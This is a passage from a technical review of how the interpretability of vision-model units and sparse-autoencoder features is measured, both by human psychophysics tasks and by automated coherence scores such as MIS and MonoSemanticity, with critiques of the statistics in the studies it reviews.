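Whether this reversal is real depends on an assumption about how often people could both see the pattern and use elimination on the same question. In the original task, a participant can work out the answer by seeing the pattern, by elimination, or by both, and otherwise guesses. Doubling the accuracy and subtracting 1 gives the share of questions worked out in any of these ways, which is 66 per cent for ResNet-50 and 60 per cent for ViT-B/32. The same calculation for the control gives the share that can be worked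 out by elimination, which is 20 per cent and 7 per cent. The share in which people saw the pattern then depends on how many of the questions they could work out by elimination were also ones where they saw the pattern.

| Where elimination works | Pattern seen, ResNet-50 (%) | Pattern seen, ViT-B/32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only in questions where people do not see the pattern | 46 | 53 |
| Equally often whether or not they see it | 57.5 | 56.9 |
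| Only in questions where they also see it | 66 | 60 |

Subtraction corresponds to the top row, in which ViT-B/32 leads. If elimination and understanding are independent, as in the middle row, the models are nearly tied. If elimination works only where people also see the pattern, it adds nothing to the score and the models keep their original order. Some overlap seems likely, since a unit whose strong and weak examples differ clearly is easy to judge by either method. Subtraction therefore probably removes too much from both scores, especially that of the model with the higher baseline.

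The 3.4-point reversal is also smaller than its margin of error, which is roughly 4 points either way if each original score is accurate to within about 2 points. The control may also overestimate how often people use elimination in the original task, because participants who see uninformative references have more reason to rely on it than participants who see a clear pattern.

We therefore can't tell from the two models' scores which is easier to interpret, with or without subtracting the baselines. The conclusion that scale brings no gain is less certain than it first appeared. Nobody has published baselines for the other seven models in the 2023 study, and variation as large as that between these two could hide a real difference or create a false one. Colin and colleagues responded by replacing the two-choice task with tasks in which people point to a feature or describe it.

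### Units against dictionary elements

Comparing features within one model avoids some of these problems, because the network and the photographs are the same in both conditions. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, first published in 2024 as *Local vs distributed representations* and revised in March 2026) uses the two-choice task to compare single units with learned directions. If superposition makes units hard to interpret, people should choose the correct image more often for the directions.

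The researchers selected 80 units for each experiment. For each unit, they used CRAFT to learn a dictionary of ten elements with non-negative matrix factorisation, to separate the patterns that the unit might mix. They tested the element that was active most often. A randomly chosen element might have captured only noise, and choosing the most important one would have favoured the dictionary, because they had not chosen the units by importance.

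This is a fair way to pair each unit with a direction, but it leaves nine of the ten elements in every dictionary untested. The results therefore describe only the most frequently active elements, and typical elements may be less coherent. They also provide little evidence about a single dictionary learned for a whole layer, which the study leaves to future work.

The researchers recruited 481 people, who gave 16,835 responses. After quality checks, 392 participants remained, about 130 in each of three experiments. In the first, which used the standard task on ResNet50, participants scored 78.8 per cent for units, compared with 83 per cent in the nine-model study, which had tested a different selection of units.

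The second experiment repeated the task with a control for elimination. The researchers looked up the ImageNet labels of the strongly activating references and searched the 400 most weakly activating images for nine with the same labels. If a unit responded most to fish, for example, the weak references would ideally also show fish, so that participants had to find a difference other than the animal. When there were too few matches, the researchers used broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general. They found matches for all but one unit, which they dropped from both conditions. The third experiment applied the same procedure to VGG16.

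| Experiment | Weak references matched by category | Dictionary elements (% correct) | Units (% correct) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, ResNet50 | No | 83.5 | 78.8 | 4.7 |
| II, ResNet50 | Yes | 85.1 | 76.2 | 8.9 |
| III, VGG16 | Yes | 81.5 | 77.1 | 4.4 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, and the advantage of dictionary elements is statistically significant in all three experiments. After correcting for lucky guesses, participants in Experiment II knew the answer to about 70 per cent of the questions about dictionary elements and 52 per cent of those about units.

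Matching the categories widened the gap in ResNet50. The score for units fell by 2.6 points, as expected if elimination had been helping participants. The score for dictionary elements rose by 1.6 points, which is small enough to be chance variation between two groups of participants. Elimination by category therefore does not seem to explain the advantage of dictionary elements.

Elimination may still contribute to the gap. The researchers looked through the questions and judged that the matching had only partly worked. Categories several levels up in WordNet are broad, so the strong and weak references could still show visibly different things. The study also has no condition with uninformative references, so the baselines for units and dictionary elements are unknown. If baselines are subtracted from the scores, elimination could account for the whole gap in Experiment II only if the baseline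 were 8.9 points higher for dictionary elements than for units. That is more than the 6.4-point difference between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, and it would have to occur despite the matching. The 4.4-point gap in VGG16 is less secure.

### Layer depth and the comparison of models

Dictionary elements from deeper layers tended to be easier to interpret. The correlation between layer depth and participants' accuracy was 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For units it was 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after the researchers corrected for testing several correlations. At a correlation of 0.35, depth accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in accuracy between elements. Many deep elements are therefore still hard to interpret, and many early ones are easy.

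The choice between units and dictionary elements also affected the comparison of the two models. With units, ResNet50 and VGG16 did not differ significantly (76.2 and 77.1 per cent). With dictionary elements, ResNet50 scored higher (85.1 against 81.5 per cent, p = 0.016). Colin and colleagues attribute this to superposition. ResNet50's dictionary elements are less closely aligned with single units than VGG16's, so testing its units one at a time would underestimate how understandable its features are.

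The explanation fits the data, but two models are too few to confirm it. ResNet-50 and VGG16 differ in design and accuracy as well as in this alignment, and any of these differences might explain the 3.6-point lead. The lead is also smaller than the difference in elimination baselines between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32.

### Whether the tested directions matter to the output

These accuracies don't measure whether the model uses the directions, so Colin and colleagues also estimated the importance of every unit and dictionary element they tested. They multiplied each direction's activation by the rate at which the model's output changes with that activation, a method called Gradient×Input. They did this for the 300 images that activated each direction most, then compared each dictionary element with its paired unit.

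In ResNet50, dictionary elements were more important than units by an average of 0.0002, with a standard deviation of 0.0018 across 78 pairs, which is not significant (p = 0.36). In VGG16, the average difference was 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across 77 pairs (p = 0.001). The VGG16 differences varied so much that the unit was probably more important in many pairs. The summary of the 2024 version claimed that the learned directions contribute more to the model's decisions. The revised paper claims only that they are at least as relevant as units, which fits these figures better.

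In this comparison, dictionary elements were more coherent and no less important. The result shows only relative importance, since two directions with almost no effect on the output would also match. Gradient×Input also estimates importance from small changes in activation, so removing a direction completely could have a different effect.

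## Asking people to point to a feature and describe it

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without answer options so that participants couldn't succeed by elimination. In one, participants click on the part of a new photograph where they expect the feature to respond. In the other, they describe the feature in a sentence. The researchers used both tasks to compare six vision transformers. An ordinary image classifier scored best overall, ahead of the newer general-purpose models.

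### Six models and one set of photographs

Two of the models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, are supervised, meaning they learned from photographs labelled by category. The other four are foundation models, which learn from very large collections without category labels and serve as the starting point for other systems. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. All four are about the size of ViT-B.

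The researchers trained an SAE on the last layer of each model, using ImageNet photographs. To choose features for the test, they grouped ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 559 broader categories and drew one photograph from each. For each photograph and model, they used Gradient×Input to pick the three features estimated to contribute most to a simple classifier trained on the model's output, which gave 1,677 questions per model. Some features were picked for several photographs, so the number of distinct features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B. The scores therefore cover only a small, apparently important part of each dictionary, about 7 per cent of CLIP's 7,680 features and 17 per cent of ViT-B's.

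For each feature, participants saw the synthesised image, photographs and heatmaps described earlier. The researchers recruited about 440 people online and kept the 377 who passed practice questions and attention checks and finished in a normal time. They analysed about 13,400 responses, including 4,470 descriptions.

### Scoring a click

Each click gets a score, called localizability, based on a heatmap of the new photograph. Participants do not see the heatmap. A method called RISE produces it by covering random parts of the photograph many times and recording the feature's response. Pixels get high values if the feature tends to respond strongly when they are visible.

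Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, an earlier study with the same task, give the formula. Let *p* be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than that of the clicked spot, and let *m* be the share whose value is no higher than the heatmap's mean. The score is

- 0.5 × *p*/*m*, if *p* is less than *m*
- 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*), otherwise

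Suppose a feature responds to beaks, and its response is at or below the mean in 70 per cent of the pixels in a photograph of a bird. A participant clicks beside the beak, on a spot where the response is at or above that of 91 per cent of the pixels. The score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.30 = 0.85. A click on the tail, where the response is at or above that of only 35 per cent of the pixels, would score 0.5 × 0.35/0.70 = 0.25.

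A model's localizability is its median score multiplied by 100, not the percentage of the time that people were right. On a heatmap like the one in the example, a value of 86 corresponds to a click that ranks above about 92 per cent of the pixels, and a value of 71 corresponds to about 83 per cent.

The researchers treat 0.5 as the chance level because a click on a spot of average value scores 0.5. Random clicks usually score less. A random click lands at or below the mean with probability *m*. Those clicks average 0.25 and the rest average 0.75, so the overall average is 0.75 − 0.5*m*. This is 0.40 in the example, and it equals 0.5 only when half the pixels are at or below the mean. Random clicks score lower on more concentrated heatmaps.

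Sensible guessing is harder to rule out. The tested features matter for classifying the photograph, so many of them probably respond to its main object. Someone who ignored the references and clicked on the bird might do well, just as people could beat chance in the occlusion task by favouring the main object. A control group that clicked without seeing any references would show how well people can do by guessing.

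### Scoring a description

The researchers call the result of the description task semanticity. They collected about three descriptions for each of 300 features per model and scored the descriptions in two ways.

Plausibility is the similarity between a description and the feature's top-activating images, as measured by CLIP. The images are small crops around the place where the feature responds, because adding detail to a description does little to raise its score on a whole photograph. In one example, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312 on the whole photograph, but on the crop the longer description scored 0.290 and the shorter one 0.261. Plausibility scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. The chance level, calculated by pairing descriptions with the images of other features, was 0.19.

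Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. Computing it requires no images, but as in any naming test, a vague or wrong name can score well.

Participants also rated their confidence in each description from 1 to 5. This rating is not part of either score, so it shows whether people know when they have understood a feature.

### The ranking

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
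|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement, and Colin and colleagues report that the differences are significant (p < 0.001). The differences in plausibility are modest. The median is 0.083 above chance for ViT-B and 0.063 for SigLIP, the lowest-scoring model, so people could usually say something relevant even about SigLIP's features.

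Participants were most confident with DINOv2, yet it came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility, so its features evidently look clearer than they are. Researchers often use DINOv2 as an example of a model with interpretable features, but this result suggests that impressions from looking at its images are poor evidence for that claim. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* that whether people can understand a model has to be measured with independent evaluators, because experts may only confirm what they already expect.

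The evidence that supervised models are easier to interpret comes mostly from ViT-B. On localizability, ViT-S leads CLIP by only 0.6 points, while ViT-B leads ViT-S by 5.7, nearly as much as it leads CLIP. The significance tests show that this particular ViT-B has clearer features than these four models, but not that another supervised model of the same size would too.

The materials may also favour supervised models. The test photographs, the SAE training data and the classifier used to select features all came from ImageNet, which is organised by object category. Supervised models learn to separate such categories, while foundation models may use many of their features for content that rarely appears in ImageNet. The same models might rank differently on medical scans or satellite images.

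*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranked DINOv2 and CLIP in the opposite order on a related question. It examined vision models connected to a language model and checked whether features became active at the patches that contained the matching content. DINOv2 did best. In CLIP, a "cat" feature was active at a patch with no cat in it. The two results are compatible because RISE finds the part of the photograph that causes a response, whichever patch vector carries it. A person could correctly click on the cat even though CLIP stores "cat" in the vector for a different patch.

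### Changing the heatmap, the judge and the dictionary

Localizability scores are only as reliable as the heatmaps used to compute them, so Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks again with another attribution method, HSIC. HSIC rates each region by how strongly the feature's response depends on whether the region is visible.

| Model | RISE | HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 |
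| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 |

All the scores fell, which is unsurprising because participants had learned the features from RISE heatmaps. The researchers conclude that the main pattern does not depend on RISE. ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The low scores of SigLIP and DINOv2 therefore depend less on RISE than the general advantage of supervised models does.

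The plausibility results are more robust. CLIP is both a judge and one of the models under test, so the researchers repeated the scoring with six other image-text models. Under all seven judges, both supervised models scored above all four foundation models, and SigLIP came last even when it was the judge. The order of the other three foundation models depended on the judge. CLIP ranked first among them when it was the judge, but below DINOv2 and DINOv3 when BLIP was. For individual descriptions, the paper's text gives correlations with the original scores of 0.74 to 0.94, while its table gives 0.70 to 0.91. This discrepancy does not affect the ranking.

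However, all the judges were trained on captions, which seldom mention textures or layouts. They may therefore give higher scores to descriptions that name objects than to equally accurate descriptions of textures or layouts. If supervised models have more features for objects, this bias would favor them whichever of these judges is used.

The SAEs reconstructed the activations of all four foundation models better than those of the supervised models, so poor reconstruction is unlikely to explain why the foundation models' features were harder to localize. The researchers also trained a second SAE on each model from different starting values. For CLIP and DINOv3, only about half the original features had a counterpart in the second SAE, even under a lenient criterion (a cosine similarity above 0.5, or an angle of less than 60 degrees). When the researchers kept only the features with counterparts,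 no model's localizability changed by more than 3.3 points, and both supervised models still scored highest.

This check varied the starting values but not the type of SAE, the size of the dictionary or the number of features active at once. A setting that suits one model may split or merge the features of another. The study also covers only the last layer. Human ratings of another vision transformer varied considerably between layers, so the ranking might differ in earlier layers. Because the features were among the three most important for a photograph, the results are weak evidence about the rest of each dictionary.

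### Locality and other predictors

Colin and colleagues looked for properties that might explain why some models scored higher. The strongest predictor was locality, the degree to which a feature's heatmap is concentrated on a few pixels. They measured it with the Hoyer index:

H = (√*n* − L1/L2)/(√*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of pixels, L1 is the sum of their values and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 0 if all pixels have the same value and 1 if only one pixel is active. With 100 pixels, H is 0.56 if 25 are equally active and 0.89 if only four are. H doesn't depend on the pixels' positions, so it is the same for four scattered pixels as for four adjacent ones.

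The researchers averaged H over each model's features and found that this average correlated with localizability (0.91, p = 0.011), plausibility (0.99, p < 0.001) and agreement (0.82, p = 0.048). They suggest that a focused response gives people something definite to look at, such as a part of an object, while with a diffuse one they have to guess what the active regions share.

The paper calls these figures Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the models, but a Spearman correlation for six models without ties can't be 0.91 or 0.99. The coefficient in that case is 1 − D/35, where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank and is always even, so the highest possible values are 1, 0.943, 0.886 and 0.829.

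The figures are probably Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves. Colin, Oliver and Serre, in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a conference abstract on the same clicks, list each model's accuracy and its match with human judgements of similarity. Both coefficients can be calculated from these scores:

| Correlation of localizability with | Published | Pearson | Spearman |
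|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.48 | −0.75 |
| Fine-grained human similarity | −0.41 | −0.41 | −0.49 |
| Coarse human similarity | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

The published values match Pearson correlations in every row. Coarse similarity concerns broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, and fine-grained similarity concerns small visual differences. The paper presents the correlation with coarse similarity as significant (p = 0.036), but it is not significant as a rank correlation, because with six models the coefficient must reach 0.886 for significance at the 5 per cent level.

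The paper gives 0.85 for the correlation between coarse similarity and agreement, which matches neither coefficient. The Pearson correlation calculated from the models' scores is only 0.58. The published value for plausibility is also 0.85, so this may be a copying error. Elsewhere, the paper claims significance only for localizability and plausibility.

With only six models, chance could also easily produce strong correlations. The researchers compared eleven properties with three measures of interpretability, which makes 33 correlations. Even if none of the properties mattered, we would expect one or two of these to fall below p = 0.05. A strict correction for 33 tests lowers the threshold to about 0.0015, and only the correlation between locality and plausibility meets it. The correlation of 0.91 with localizability is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.99.

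Even a real correlation would not show that focused features are easier to understand. Participants learned each feature partly from its heatmaps, and a diffuse heatmap is a poor hint even when the feature is coherent. A feature for open sky, for example, would score low on locality. RISE may also produce blurrier heatmaps for some models than for others, which would lower both the locality and the localizability of those models' features. Showing participants the photographs without heatmaps would help separate these explanations.

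### Is there a trade-off with performance?

None of the correlations between interpretability and task performance was significant, but that is not enough to support Colin and colleagues' firm conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to capability and that the gap between the models is not a trade-off. All six correlations with classification and segmentation (labelling each region of an image) were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. For classification and localizability, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.93 to 0.54, which includes both a strong trade-off and a moderate benefit. Only the correlations with perceptual grouping, the ability to tell which patches belong to the same object, were close to zero. High accuracy does not guarantee understandable features, since DINOv2 has the highest accuracy of the six models (84 per cent) and the lowest localizability.

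The earlier study by Colin and colleagues tested DINOv2, DINOv3 and a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had trained further to match people's judgements of which images look alike. With 119 participants, localizability was 71.2 for DINOv2, 78.1 for DINOv3 and 86.8 for the aligned version. The aligned version was significantly better than the other two. The 6.9-point difference between DINOv2 and DINOv3 was not significant in an analysis that allowed for variation between participants and between images. ViT-B's leads over CLIP and DINOv3 in the larger study are slightly smaller than that, and it would be useful to know whether they are significant in the same analysis.

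The extra training used fine-grained judgements, but how often the six models matched these judgements did not predict their localizability. This is probably because the models differed so little. They matched between 83.5 and 87.8 per cent of the judgements, whereas the aligned version matched 95.5 per cent. Differences of a few points may be too small to affect localizability, even if a large increase improves it.

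On inspection, the aligned model's features seemed more localised but visually less rich, so people may have found them easier because they were simpler. This was the only deliberately altered model the researchers tested. Its localizability was 15.6 points higher than the original's, but its ImageNet accuracy was lower, at 77 per cent compared with 84 per cent.

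## Automated scores of coherence

Human tests are too expensive to run on every feature. The nine-model study of single units cost at least 12,000 US dollars for 767 units, or about 16 dollars per unit. At that rate, testing all 65,536 features of Kulkarni and colleagues' SAE would cost about a million dollars, and researchers would have to pay again whenever they retrained the SAE. Researchers have therefore developed automated scores, which measure either how similar a feature's examples are or how well a description predicts the feature's activations.

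To replace human tests, a score has to agree with human results on individual features, including features that the researchers did not use to design the score. If a score matches only the averages of whole models, an analyst can't use it to decide which features to trust. Agreement will never be perfect, because human results are noisy. If 30 people answer questions about a unit and their true accuracy is 80 per cent, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about 7 points.

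Zimmermann and colleagues released the responses from their nine-model study so that others could develop automated scores. They also tested two simple properties of the activations: how concentrated a unit's activation was in one part of the image, and how few images activated the unit. Neither had a meaningful relationship with people's accuracy, though the researchers had expected both to make units easier for people to interpret. This is another reason to be cautious about the strong correlation between locality and interpretability across six vision transformers, although that study compared model averages and used SAE features.

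### Similarity between the top images

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, proposed an index based on the five images that activate a direction *u* most strongly:

II(*u*) = (1/M) Σⱼ Σₖ sim(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here M is 5, x₁ to x₅ are the images, and both sums run over all five. The paper calls the index an average, but the formula divides the sum of 25 terms by 5 rather than 25, which changes the scale but not the ranking.

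The researchers tried three measures of similarity: average colour, class label, and LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in several layers of a trained image classifier. Most of their results use LPIPS.

Their comparison with people tested LPIPS, not the index itself. They wrote a program that did the two-choice task by picking the query image closest to any of the nine strongly activating references, then measured how well its choices matched those of participants in the nine-model study. In early layers of ResNet-50, the agreement reached an AUC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was weaker in later layers, so they limited the rest of their analysis of the network to an early layer. The human data therefore support the index only modestly and indirectly, and only for the simple patterns that early layers detect.

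In that layer, directions found with k-means scored higher than single units and SAE features. But k-means directions also beat units in a network with random weights. A random network still gives similar activations to images with similar colours and textures, so a direction can have similar top images without representing anything the model learned.

### The Machine Interpretability Score

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed a score that imitates the two-choice task more closely. It uses DreamSim, a similarity measure whose developers trained it to match people's judgements of which images look alike. The calculation has four steps:

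1. Compare the strong query (the one that activates the unit) with both sets of references. Let Δ₊ be its average similarity to the strongly activating references minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones.
2. Do the same for the weak query, which gives Δ₋.
3. Convert the difference into a probability of answering correctly, *p* = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
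4. Average *p* over 20 questions about the same unit.

The constant α controls how quickly the probability approaches 1. The researchers set it to 0.16 using 5 per cent of the units that have human scores. The printed formula multiplies the difference by α, but DreamSim similarities lie between −1 and 1, so *p* could then never exceed 0.65. The paper reports scores up to 0.99, so the code presumably divides by 0.16 instead.

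For example, suppose the strong query has an average similarity of 0.5 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the weak query has 0.3 and 0.4. Then Δ₊ is 0.2, Δ₋ is −0.1, and the difference is 0.3. Dividing by 0.16 gives 1.875, which corresponds to a probability of 0.87.

The probability would be the same if the strong query were equally similar to both sets and the weak query were 0.3 closer to the weak references than to the strong ones. The score therefore allows the same elimination shortcut that Colin and colleagues found in the human task. Agreement with people doesn't remove this problem, because their answers are affected by it too.

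Across the units in the nine-model study, the correlation between the score and people's accuracy was 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the researchers estimated was possible given the noise in the human data. For model averages, the correlation was 0.98.

They also tested the score's predictions on new units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, picking the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. They recruited 236 people to answer questions about these units. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation was 0.85, but choosing units from the two extremes makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

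### What the score found in 835 models

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. Much of the difference between models came from their least interpretable units, since the best units scored about equally well in every model.

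Across 835 models, those that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Chance is unlikely to explain this, although many of the models are variants of one another and so aren't independent evidence. The comparison of six vision transformers was too small to detect a correlation of this size. Accuracy accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in scores. The scores also cover only single units, so a more accurate model might have equally coherent features that are harder to find because they are spread over many units.

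Wider layers scored higher on average, as one would expect if superposition makes units harder to interpret. But wide layers may differ from narrow ones in other ways, such as depth.

The researchers also scored one ResNet-50 throughout its training. Before training, the units responded mainly to colour, and their average score was above chance. The average rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training images, then fell as accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and basic shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones. A high score can therefore mean that a unit is simple, or even untrained. Scoring an untrained network or SAE alongside the trained one shows how much of the score comes from training.

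In a first exploratory test, the researchers found no systematic difference between a layer's units and the features of two types of SAE. But people who rated features of a vision transformer found SAE features clearly more interpretable. The task may explain part of the discrepancy. Most images don't activate a given SAE feature, so the weakly activating references are chosen arbitrarily from thousands of images with zero activation. These references give little help in ruling out wrong answers, whereas the weakest images for an ordinary unit often share a pattern of their own.

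### The MonoSemanticity score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, designed a score for SAE features that does not require choosing a fixed number of top images. It compares every pair of images in a large dataset and gives more weight to pairs that both activate the feature strongly:

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Both sums run over all pairs of different images. The similarity sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the two images' embeddings from an image encoder, usually DINOv2. The activations aₙ and aₘ are rescaled so that the feature's lowest activation in the dataset becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1.

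Suppose three images have rescaled activations of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, and no other image activates the feature:

| Pair | Similarity | Weight | Similarity × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.720 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.024 |
| Total | | 0.98 | 0.764 |

The score is 0.764/0.98, or about 0.78. An unweighted average of the three similarities would be 0.47, because the third image would count as much as the others even though it barely activates the feature.

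The example works only if the dataset also contains images with zero activation, as any realistic dataset would for a sparse feature. If the three images were the whole dataset, rescaling would reduce the lowest activation from 0.1 to 0. Only the first pair would then have any weight, and the score would be 0.90.

The formula in an earlier version of the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. That formula would give 0.25 for the three images, and almost zero once the dataset included thousands of images that don't activate the feature. Both versions report the same scores for SAE features, some as high as 1.00, so the researchers must have used the published formula.

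### Agreement with people

To test the score, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 top-activating images for each of two features or units and asked which set's images looked more alike and focused on the same thing. They collected 1,000 comparisons from 71 online workers and used the majority answer from three people for each. The majority chose the set with the higher score in 82.8 per cent of comparisons. Agreement rose from 56.6 per cent when the scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100 per cent when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

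The overall figure gives equal weight to all score differences between 0 and 0.9, but in a real SAE most differences are small. In one of the SAEs described below, the mean score is 0.23 and the standard deviation is 0.19. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two randomly chosen features would typically differ by about 0.2, and people would agree with the score in about 70 per cent of comparisons. The score is therefore much better at separating very coherent features from incoherent ones than at ranking typical features.

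The study also cannot show whether people can name the pattern or predict what else will activate the feature, because its question is only about whether images look similar, which is what the score measures.

### Width, sparsity and type of SAE

Pach and colleagues used the score to compare SAEs trained on CLIP. A BatchTopK SAE activates a fixed average of K features per image. A Matryoshka SAE also requires smaller, nested groups of features to reconstruct the activations on their own. The table gives the mean and highest scores from the paper's appendix for CLIP's last layer, with K set to 20.

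| Features, relative to the size of the layer | BatchTopK, mean | BatchTopK, highest | Matryoshka, mean | Matryoshka, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SAE (single units) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 times | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 4 times | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| 16 times | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| 64 times | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

The paper concludes that wider SAEs give better scores, but this is clearly true only of the best feature. The highest score tends to rise with the number of features, even if typical features are no better. The mean score peaks when the SAE is four times the size of the layer, then falls. A wider SAE still contains more features above any given score, so it may suit an analyst who wants to find some coherent features. However, a randomly chosen feature is less likely to be coherent.

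A score of 1.00 may be a bad sign, because images can reach it only if the encoder represents them as practically identical. This suggests that the feature responds to a few copies or near-copies of the same photograph.

The Matryoshka SAEs had higher mean coherence scores than the BatchTopK SAEs at most sizes, but not at the largest. The advantage was small compared with the variation between features. The Matryoshka SAEs' reconstructions were also slightly worse, by about 3 percentage points at the smallest size and 1 point at the largest.

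Sparsity had a larger effect. As K rose from 1 to 50, the mean score fell from 0.37 to 0.07, while the share of variation in activations that the SAE reproduced rose from 31.3 to 74.9 per cent. With K set to 1, an SAE describes an image with a single feature, as k-means does. This setting is therefore a poor choice for explaining what a model represents in an image, even though it has the highest mean score.

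### Why single units score so low

Single units in CLIP's last layer all score close to 0.0135, with a standard deviation of 0.0002, though they can't all be equally incoherent. The formula gives them nearly identical scores because units, unlike SAE features, are active to some degree on almost every image. After rescaling, an average image might have an activation of 0.5, so a pair of average images would have a quarter of the weight of a pair of top images. A dataset of 50,000 images has 1.25 billion pairs, and only 120 of them come from the top 16 images. The score is therefore close to the average similarity of any two images, whether or not the unit's strongest examples share a pattern.

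This makes the comparison between units and SAE features less informative than it looks. The researchers found that about 90 per cent of the features in an SAE the same size as the layer scored higher than the original units. The higher scores show that the features respond to narrower sets of images, but a unit could have very coherent top images and still score 0.01. The human ratings described earlier are better evidence that SAE features are more coherent than units.

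### Dependence on the encoder

The MonoSemanticity score depends heavily on the encoder used to measure the similarity between images. Switching from DINOv2 to a version of CLIP raises the average score for single units from 0.01 to 0.48, because CLIP assigns fairly high similarity even to unrelated images. A score of 0.5 would therefore be excellent with DINOv2 but close to the single-unit average with CLIP. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same encoder and similar images.

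The choice of encoder has less effect on the ranking of features. In Pach and colleagues' user study, scores from DINOv2 and CLIP matched people's judgements about equally often, and with both encoders, SAE features scored higher than units. However, both encoders summarise whole images. A feature for stripes might respond to zebras and a striped menu, which most encoders would represent very differently, so it would score low even though people could easily name the pattern. A feature for a particular breed of dog would score high because its top images are alike in every respect.

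The same problem may explain why features from CLIP's earlier layers score poorly. In the 11th layer, the SAEs' mean scores were 0.03 to 0.06 with DINOv2, compared with 0.12 to 0.23 in the last layer. Earlier features may be less coherent, but people who rated another vision transformer's features found that many early-layer ones made sense only after they saw the relevant patch. Comparing crops around the active region instead of whole images would score such features more fairly.

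Scoring a model's features with the model's own embeddings can also hide its mistakes. If CLIP embeds two kinds of object similarly, a CLIP feature may respond to both and still score as coherent. Pach and colleagues avoided this in their main results by scoring CLIP's features with DINOv2.

### Scoring a description

Other scores test a feature through a written description of it. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a study of language models, describes three steps: a model writes the description from examples, researchers test how well the description predicts activations, and they combine the results for all features. Bills and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023 with a test called simulation, in which GPT-4 estimates how strongly each example activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues' Delphi system (2024) uses detection, where a model only decides whether an example fits the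 description. Detection and cheaper open models together reduced the cost by a factor of about 150.

Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, applied detection to images. They showed GPT-4.1 images that activate a feature and images that don't, and had it describe the difference. They then gave it the description and up to 200 new images, half of which activated the feature, and had it judge which images fit the description. This automates the earlier experiment in which 16 people predicted activations from their own descriptions.

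The researchers report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted images that activate the feature) and recall (the share of activating images that are accepted). They treat 50 per cent as chance, which is correct for a judge who accepts half the images at random. But a description vague enough to fit every image would have a precision of 50 per cent, a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 of 67 per cent. Many of the reported scores are close to that figure, so readers need the precision to interpret them. With randomly chosen contrasting images, precision was 70 to 72 per cent on all three datasets, which shows that the descriptions helped the judge separate the images.

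CoSy, which Laura Kopf and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests a feature's description by generating images from it and checking whether they activate the feature more than unrelated control images do. It needs no judge, and the generated images are less likely to repeat the accidental background of the original examples. But a description may fail because the image generator drew the concept badly.

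### Bad descriptions and incoherent features

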